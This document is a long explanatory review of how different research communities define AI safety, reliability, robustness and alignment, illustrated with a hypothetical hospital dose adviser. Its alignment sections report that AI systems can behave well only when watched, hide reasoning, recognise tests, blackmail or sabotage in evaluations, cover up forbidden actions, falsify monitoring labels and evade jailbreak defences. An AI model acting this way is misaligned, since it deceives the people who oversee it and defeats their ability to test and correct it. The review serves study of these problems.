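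The papers gave much more attention to transparency than to reliability or safety. The review lists ten papers under transparency and three under reliability and robustness. When Mehrotra and colleagues checked the papers for the properties listed in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, they found transparency in 21 of the 43 but safety and reliability in only three each. They ask whether it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness without studying its safety. These counts are limited by the search word, because the search would have missed a conference paper about safety that never used the word "trustworthiness".

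The papers also offered little evidence. Of the 43, 34 did not explicitly verify or validate what they said about trustworthiness. (The review's discussion puts this at "nearly half", but 34 out of 43 is almost four-fifths.) Among the other nine, surveys were the most common method. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse trust, which is a state of mind, with trustworthiness, which depends on the system. A survey could show that nurses trust the adviser even if the doses it recommends are wrong.

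### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act turned the expert group's ideas into binding duties for high-risk systems, meaning those whose purpose could affect people's safety or rights. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the manufacturer must assess the system before selling it and monitor it afterwards. If a later change was not foreseen in that assessment and affects compliance, the manufacturer must assess the system again.

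Article 15 of the Act requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. The manufacturer must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour, including with corrupted training data or adversarial examples.

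Machine-learning researchers would put some of this under different headings. They usually treat the altered images that fooled neural networks in 2013 as a robustness problem, but the Act covers such attacks under cybersecurity, and NIST also lists them as a security concern. The Act uses "robustness" for something closer to the backup pumps and fail-safe signals of safety engineering.

The Act gives no figure for an "appropriate" level. The engineers' standard IEC 61508 sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures for each integrity level, but under the Act the dose adviser's manufacturer would have to choose a target and defend it. The EU intends harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. These are European standards written at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a company following one meets the parts of the law it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed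 their original deadline of April 2025 and were still drafting when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties.

The European Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, which in the original Act included medical devices, apply from August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system kept its original date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore describes the law as partly applicable now and fully in effect in 2028.

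The amendments did not change the high-risk duties on risk management, data and human oversight. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time.

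## What do machine-learning researchers measure when they call a model robust or reliable?

Robustness and reliability researchers measure how much a model's performance falls when its inputs change, and how often it gets the same result when it repeats a task. These measurements have exact definitions, but the words "robustness" and "reliability" are used more loosely. Both words come from software engineering. In *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, Scaramuzza (2025) quotes Bertrand Meyer's definition of robustness as the ability to react appropriately to abnormal conditions, and a definition of reliability by Steve McConnell that is close to the one safety engineers use. Scaramuzza writes that in AI, robustness often means resilience against an attacker, and reliability includes how well a model handles new cases.

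### The worst small change

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial robustness its standard mathematical form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The developer's task is to

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

- *x* is an input, such as a patient's blood results, and *y* is the right answer for it.
- *f* is the model, and θ stands for the numbers inside it that training adjusts.
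- δ is a change to the input, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the largest size allowed.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- E is the average over all the pairs of *x* and *y* that the model might meet.

For each input, an attacker looks for the change of size at most ε that most increases the model's loss. The developer then chooses the model's parameters, θ, to keep the average of these worst-case losses low. If ε is zero, the attacker can't change the input, and this is ordinary training.

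Suppose the right rate for a patient is 2 millilitres an hour and the dose adviser proposes this rate. The laboratory's readings can be off by 5%, so a tester sets ε to 5% and tries every reading within that range. If the worst of them makes the adviser propose 3 millilitres an hour, the loss for this patient is based on an error of 1, although the ordinary error was zero. The formula takes the worst change for each patient but then averages over patients, so the result can be low even if the dose jumps for a few of them.

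Madry and colleagues trained a model on images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, that had been altered to fool it. The model classified about 87% of ordinary images correctly, but only 46% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. By 2024 the best published models had reached about 74% on the same kind of test.

That progress doesn't carry over easily to language models, because text has no natural ε. An attacker can rewrite a whole request, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recently published defences for language models, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. A September 2026 review by Pan, Hong and Xie, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, still lists poisoned documents and false memories planted by attackers among the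 ways an AI system can fail.

### A different hospital

Distribution shift can occur without an attacker. It happens when a model trained on data from one distribution, P, is used on data from another, Q. Researchers measure the model's robustness to that shift by comparing its average loss or accuracy under Q with its average under P. If the adviser proposes an acceptable dose for 95% of patients in the hospital that supplied its training records and 88% in another hospital, its accuracy is seven percentage points lower there.

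Even a small shift in the test data can lower a model's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a large image collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs.

A result of this kind covers only the Q that somebody tested. An adviser that works with a new brand of blood analyser may still fail on children. Safety engineers therefore write down an operational design domain and keep the product inside it, whereas machine-learning researchers more often measure how quickly performance drops outside it.

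### Knowing when it may be wrong

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the doses that the adviser proposes with 80% confidence, 80% should be acceptable. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. This average is called the expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were typically overconfident, and that adjusting a single number after training removed most of the error.

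But calibration isn't enough to show a nurse which doses to check. If the adviser is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every patient, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the nurse tell good doses from bad ones. Researchers call how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and they measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

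The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The adviser that always reports 70% scores 0.21. If it reported 95% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones, it would score about 0.03.

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer when this confidence is low. Researchers measure the model's coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. Suppose the adviser is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000. If it handles only the 600 patients it is most confident about and gets 12 of them wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error rate falls from 10% to 2%. A pharmacist then has to set the dose for the other 400.

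### Twelve measures for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas and applies them to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The paper tests 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. They used the 165 questions in its validation set, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks such as changing a booking or paying a refund. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

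Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and had another language model, GPT-4o, check the record of the agent's actions for broken rules. From these results they computed twelve measures in four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

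| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of a task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities in different runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
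| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on solved tasks and on failed tasks |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome on each task, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better |
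| Safety | Compliance | Tasks without a broken rule, as a share of all tasks |
| Safety | Harm | Average severity where the agent broke a rule, subtracted from 1 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score alone standing for predictability. It leaves out safety.

### Half right in two ways

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times and succeed in half of all their runs. Agent A always solves the same five tasks and always fails the other five. Its *p* is 1 or 0 on every task, so (2*p* − 1)² is always 1 and the agent scores 1. Agent B solves every task in five runs out of ten, so its *p* is always 0.5 and it scores 0.

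Both agents have an accuracy of 50%, but A is much easier to use because its owner can learn which five tasks to give it. The measure depends only on consistency, so an agent that never solves any task also scores 1.

The formula corrects a mistake in the preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the earlier version gave zero to every task on which an agent's runs did not all have the same outcome. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five now gets 0.36 for that task. With only five runs per task, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would still average about 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure.

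### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of new models, accuracy improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. According to Princeton's dashboard, average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranged from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

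The four dimensions moved differently:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and how much varied widely between models.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
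- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, for example in a refund.

The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how they are scored. Robustness is measured relative to an agent's normal accuracy, so an inaccurate agent gets full marks if its accuracy doesn't fall during the test. The least accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room for later models to improve. The test of failing tools was also mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software makes 20% of calls fail but retries each failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls fail permanently.

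Predictability has the opposite problem, because it can rise with accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task would score 0.33 for predictability if it solved 17% of tasks and 0.83 if it solved 80%. In both cases, its confidence would not distinguish the tasks it solves from those it fails. Predictability also accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference between the most and the least reliable agents on the dashboard. Some of the measured gain in reliability is therefore probably a gain in accuracy, which strengthens the main finding.

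Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. Their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, and each agent ran inside only one set of supporting software per benchmark. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested. GPT-4o can also make mistakes as a judge. While auditing their software, the researchers found that agents could sometimes reach the answers to GAIA in a file on the test machine or on public websites, and they blocked this access before producing the final results.

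### Have newer models caught up?

The dashboard includes no model released after May 2026, but two later benchmarks measure consistency by repeating each task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, and in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks.

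Li and colleagues call this a steep drop in reliability. But Claude Opus 5 is much closer to a perfectly consistent agent than to one with the same chance of success on every task. With the same average, the consistent agent would succeed all 20 times on 66.5% of the tasks, while an agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would do so on about 0.03%. Most of Claude Opus 5's failures are on tasks that it fails often, and an owner could learn not to give it those tasks.

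Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, two models that anyone can download, were much less consistent. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of its runs, about nine percentage points below Claude Opus 5, but solved only 17.6% of tasks in all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B solved about 89% of tasks at least once in 20 runs but only about 11% every time, so a user would have much more trouble learning which tasks to give it.

Even the leading models are inconsistent on harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven current models five times on each of 100 programming tasks written by experienced engineers.

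| Model | Average score | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 |

On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model got full marks all five times. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the tasks because current models found them difficult, so these figures understate how consistent the models are on everyday programming. However, the researchers discarded and repeated runs that hit a limit on steps or length, which made the models look more consistent on these tasks. This happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5, and a customer would have counted those runs as failures.

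Of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 would better suit someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right has more reason to choose GPT-6 Astra. Neither benchmark measured calibration, so their results update only some of Rabanser and colleagues' findings.

### Failures per mile

Benchmarks produce a success rate per task. Reliability engineers usually want a failure rate per hour or per mile, and Pan and colleagues show why. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Zoox's self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode 0.593 times per 1,000 miles, about seven times as often as Waymo's, which did so 0.083 times. Waymo's cars still had more dropouts in total, 224 to Zoox's 58, because they drove many more miles. Even the rate per mile doesn't measure danger, since a car can drop out without crashing, or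 do something dangerous while staying in autonomous mode.

The equivalent for the dose adviser would be the number of wrong infusion rates per 1,000 hours of infusion. To count them, a hospital would first have to decide what makes a rate wrong and which wards the figure covers. Pan and colleagues require both decisions, and documented evidence, for any claim about reliability. As with a safety case, someone has to renew the evidence when the manufacturer changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

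Rabanser and colleagues accept that they don't measure reliability in this classical sense. They argue that researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a failure for an agent, or which mix of tasks it will face, and should start measuring behaviour while they work on those questions. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but a hospital can't use a reliability score of 0.87 to estimate how many errors to expect in a month. Pan and colleagues say that no public collection of field records yet supports such estimates for agents.

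Their review adds two dimensions to the four. Recoverability covers how quickly people can detect a failure and whether they can undo it. Governability covers whether they can audit and restrict the system over time. Unlike a benchmark, the review also counts a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and declining to answer when the evidence is too weak as a success.

Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying the failure rates of several agents as if they were independent. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, like two pumps on one power supply.

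### Safety as a part of reliability

Safety engineers treat safety and reliability as separate attributes, but Rabanser and colleagues make safety one dimension of reliability. They use the word narrowly, for limits on the harm an agent does when something goes wrong. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

Severity is 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the worst. An agent that commits one of the worst violations, such as deleting a customer database, in 1% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a low violation in 4% of its tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, though few companies would consider the two equally acceptable.

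Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average for this reason. They want users to treat any decline in safety as a separate warning, so that good consistency cannot make up for rare disasters. That helps, but the safety score is itself an average and can still hide a disaster. The agent with the second-highest reliability on the dashboard has a safety score of 0.97, although it broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and those violations were, on average, slightly above medium severity. A buyer would need to see the worst violations individually.

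The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, so a high robustness score in it doesn't show that the worst-case loss in Madry's formula is low. Nor does the study cover value alignment, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

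## What do alignment researchers mean by an aligned system?

Alignment researchers usually call an AI system aligned when it is trying to do what its developer or user wants. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", calls this intent alignment and defined it this way on the AI risk research podcast AXRP in 2021.

The word "trying" separates alignment from reliability. Suppose a nurse wants a safe rate and the dose adviser confuses two drugs with similar names. The adviser has failed, but it is still intent-aligned because it was aiming for the safe rate. An adviser with a different aim is not intent-aligned, even if it proposes good doses for years because they happen to serve that aim.

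### How "AI safety" and "AI alignment" split

Researchers have not always used the word so narrowly. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, describes how the field's labels changed. People who feared that AI could cause human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. Krueger thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Around the same time, others began to use "AI alignment" for the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from turning against people in pursuit of goals that people don't share.

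The term "AI safety" caught on with people who did not share the original fear of extinction. Yarin Gal, the British institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had popularised "existential safety" because "AI safety" no longer identified them. By 2021, when Krueger wrote a doctoral thesis, "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on extinction risk.

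The meaning of "alignment" then broadened too. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger traces this to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 only continued text, so a user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model complete it. The model could already translate, and alignment techniques made it a usable product by teaching it to follow instructions. Many AI researchers now use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what they want, whereas Krueger's older sense was getting it to *want* to do what they want.

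"AI safety" has again become shorthand for extinction risk, although it also covers other concerns. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is one participant's account, and its explanation of why people chose the term "AI safety" is a judgement about their motives.

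### Four senses of "aligned"

The developer of the language model behind the hospital's adviser could call that model aligned in at least four senses, and each sense allows some behaviour that another rules out.

| Sense | The adviser is aligned if it | But it might still |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Tries to do what its operator wants | Help an operator who wants to harm a patient |
| Good values | Acts on good values | Override a doctor's order that it judges to be wrong |
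| Written specification | Follows the document that sets out how it should behave | Follow a rule that is wrong for this ward |
| Refusal | Turns down harmful requests | Refuse to tell a pharmacist the lethal dose needed to set an alarm |

Krueger uses a translation app to distinguish the first two meanings. The app only has to translate on request, so intent alignment is enough. An agent that acts on its own initiative has to guess what its owner would want, and if its values are slightly wrong, the owner may not be able to regain control.

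Anthropic trains its Claude models to act in line with a written specification that it calls a constitution. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes refusal among its goals and counts obeying a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, as an alignment failure. A model that obeys a jailbreak does what its user wants but not what its developer wants, so even intent alignment depends on whose intent counts.

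Some people also use "aligned" for a model that reliably carries out its tasks. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that on this view, aligning a model just means making it better at its tasks. It argues that researchers often disagree about both what they are aligning and what they are aligning it with. One team may be correcting a model's answers while another is trying to change the aims behind them.

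### Is "alignment" an empty word?

Some critics doubt that "alignment" has any fixed meaning, because it is used in so many senses. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that unites people because each group can give it a different meaning. Few people object to the general idea of aligning AI with human values, but objections arise when someone has to specify which values, and whose. Kirk and colleagues list papers that align AI with people's wants, motives, goals, expectations or norms of communication. Others align it with people's preferences, which may be stated, revealed by their choices or idealised.

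Developers have to define "aligned" more precisely when they train a model, because they must tell the people who rate its answers what to look for. Kirk and colleagues divide this task into two decisions. A hospital training a model to advise on doses could ask its pharmacists which of two proposed doses is better, or it could name a specific quality, such as caution. It could then define that quality in a written guide and treat disagreement among the pharmacists as error, or let them use their own definitions and treat the disagreement as information. Each combination could produce a different model, and the hospital could call any of them aligned. Kirk and colleagues want developers to state which choices they made. Even a detailed guide leaves room for judgement. In one project the researchers reviewed, raters often disagreed despite having precise definitions of qualities such as safety.

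Later reviews found much the same problem. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) examined 172 papers and found that their definitions of value alignment varied, were often shallow, and were sometimes missing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats Khlaaf's complaint that measurements of value alignment are subjective at best. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that when alignment depends on what people intended, they can easily reconstruct the intention afterwards. For example, a hospital could decide after an overdose what its adviser was supposed to do.

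Christiano had partly answered this charge in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He takes no strong view on whether "alignment" is the right name for getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, but argues that the problem needs some name to distinguish it from others, such as working out what people want. This is a good defence of intent alignment as an idea, and the other senses in the table are also specific enough that a system could fail to meet them. "Safe" likewise means little until an engineer states the context of use and the acceptable risk.

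The criticism still applies to anyone who calls a model "aligned" without giving a target. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* proposes setting the target beforehand and judging the system against it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) instead defines the problem by its structure, borrowing from the economics of delegation. Under this definition, misalignment arises when someone delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective is badly specified or one side has information the other lacks.

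### Stating the objective and getting the system to adopt it

Even a developer with a precise target must state the right objective, which alignment researchers call outer alignment, and train a system that adopts it, which they call inner alignment.

If an adviser damages patients' kidneys because its objective includes only blood pressure, it has an outer alignment problem. Suppose the hospital corrects this and rewards the adviser only when patients recover. If almost every patient who recovered on the training ward had blood pressure in a certain range, the adviser might learn to aim for that range instead of recovery. On another ward, where that range is dangerous for some patients, the adviser would still skilfully bring their blood pressure into the range.

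Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, so the objective was correct. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

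When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. It had apparently learned to move right, and further tests supported this explanation over the alternative that it was heading for the end wall.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour. If τ is a record of the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes, then

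p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

is the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing a goal. The sum runs over possible goals *R*, and η(*R*) is how likely each goal was thought to be beforehand. A second probability, p_device(τ), assumes that the agent has no goal and is just following some fixed pattern of behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in new conditions and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. In other words, the agent does badly while still acting as if it had a goal. The researchers calculated both probabilities only in a simple grid world.

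Another of their experiments shows why a correct reward may not be enough. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fitted "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well, so they did not determine which one the agent learned.

More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another solution, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward there. But the researchers knew which two goals the agent had confused. The hospital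 would have to suspect that its adviser was aiming at blood pressure before it could choose training cases that correct this.

### Why robustness is not enough

Robustness researchers could reasonably call the CoinRun result an ordinary failure under distribution shift, and Langosco and colleagues classify it that way too. Alignment researchers also distinguish an agent that has lost its skills from one that still has them but uses them for the wrong purpose. A robustness score does not capture this difference. If moving the coin cuts two agents' success rates from 90% to 20%, their scores are equal, even if one falls into the first pit and the other runs expertly past the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second agent's failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes.

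Alignment researchers worry most about a system that behaves well only while people are watching, unlike the CoinRun agent, whose mistake was easy to see. Training rewards the behaviour that developers can see. If a system has the wrong goal and understands that its developers will retrain it or switch it off if they find out, it has a reason, whatever that goal is, to behave well in training and testing and to pursue the goal once it can get away with it. In a test that it recognises, it may give the same answers as a system that shares its developers' goal, so the test would not distinguish the two.

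Current models sometimes recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on a set of alignment tests. The model was better than its predecessors at noticing that it was being tested, and it acted accordingly. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The 0% score was therefore misleading, although this does not show that the model had a hidden long-term goal.

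Such thoughts may also be missing from a model's output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into sentences and found cases where the model's belief that it was in a test did not appear in its output. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that the problem is growing, as Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to check.

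### How far alignment training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 with fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Then they gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

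| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same dilemmas and reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

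Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Training on the advice was the most efficient, although in those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. It also gave the best results in a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

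They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories did not target blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that recognised its tests, had been trained on dilemmas like these, while Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A developer that trains a model on the test it uses to detect misbehaviour can therefore make the test less informative without removing much of the misbehaviour.

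Chen and colleagues found further evidence that improvements can carry over. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic published case studies in July 2026 of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

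These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to particular tests, mostly using models that were already old. They did not claim that it would carry over to every situation. They also admit that they cannot fully explain why their methods work, which makes it hard to predict where those methods will fail.

The word "aligned" can hide this uncertainty. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but worries greatly about future ones. Krueger objects that when developers call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems so to them. Krueger calls finding out whether it really is aligned "the assurance problem", and safety engineers use "assurance" in a similar sense.

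## Which words change meaning between communities, and how would each describe the same incident?

The table lists eight words, including "assurance", that the four communities often use differently. It gives a common meaning of each word in each community, though individual researchers often depart from it. The misunderstandings in the last column are invented.

| Word | Safety engineers | Trustworthy-AI community | Robustness and reliability researchers | Alignment researchers | A possible misunderstanding |
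|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated use | One property on a list with fairness, privacy and others | Limits on the harm an agent does when it goes wrong | Preventing accidents with AI, up to human extinction | A developer calls a model safe to release, and a hospital thinks it is safe to connect to a pump |
| Assurance | Justified confidence in a stated claim | Audits and certificates that show compliance | Little used; test scores take its place | Monitoring and controlling a running system | A regulator asks for an argument and receives a monitoring tool |
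| Risk | Likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | Possible harm to rights as well as health; "high-risk" is also a legal category | Average loss over the inputs a model may meet | Often the chance of a catastrophe | A model passes for low-risk because its average loss is low, although its rare errors kill |
| Failure | A part does not do what its specification requires | A system breaks a requirement, such as equal treatment | A wrong answer or an unfinished task | A system does what its developers did not want, perhaps skilfully | An engineer reports that no part failed, and the public hears that nothing went wrong |
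| Specification | A document that designers write and testers check against | The stated purpose and the duties attached to it | The right answers in a data set | The objective a system receives, which may not match what people want | An engineer asks for the specification and gets a reward function |
| Verification | Checking that a product meets its requirements | Letting outsiders check that a system meets expectations | Proving that no small change to an input alters the answer | Checking what a model is really aiming at | A buyer takes a proof about small changes for a check of the whole product |
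| Trustworthiness | Close to dependability | Meeting stakeholders' expectations in a way that people can check | Stable accuracy and well-calibrated confidence | Good behaviour even when nobody is watching | A privacy certificate reassures someone who is worried about hidden goals |
| Security | Protection against attackers, who can also cause accidents | Resistance to tampering with data or models | Often part of robustness, because attackers alter inputs | Protecting a model from thieves, and other people from the model | A company announces a "security incident", and readers can't tell whether the intruder was a person or a model |

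People who define "risk" differently can rank the same products differently. Suppose one dose adviser is wrong by 0.1 millilitres an hour for each of 1,000 patients. Another is right for 999 of them and wrong by 100 millilitres an hour for the last. If loss is the size of the error, both have an average loss of 0.1, and a machine-learning researcher would say they carry the same risk. A safety engineer would consider the second adviser far more dangerous because it could kill someone.

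Communities differ on where a "specification" comes from. Engineers write theirs down before they test the product. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that some of a user's intentions may have no precise formal statement, so a system may have to learn its specification from data. For example, a dose adviser could learn what a good dose is from pharmacists' ratings. But if the pharmacists overlooked kidney damage, the learned specification would omit it too, and testing against that specification would not reveal the problem. The hospital would need some other standard to test against.

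### Two meanings of "assurance"

The engineers' sense of "assurance" differs from the one in the DeepMind scheme that Francis Rhys Ward described for the University of York. That scheme, published in 2018, divides the technical problems of AI safety into three areas:

- Specification is about giving the system the right aim, and includes alignment.
- Robustness is about how the system copes with disturbances where it operates.
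- Assurance is about monitoring and controlling the system while it runs.

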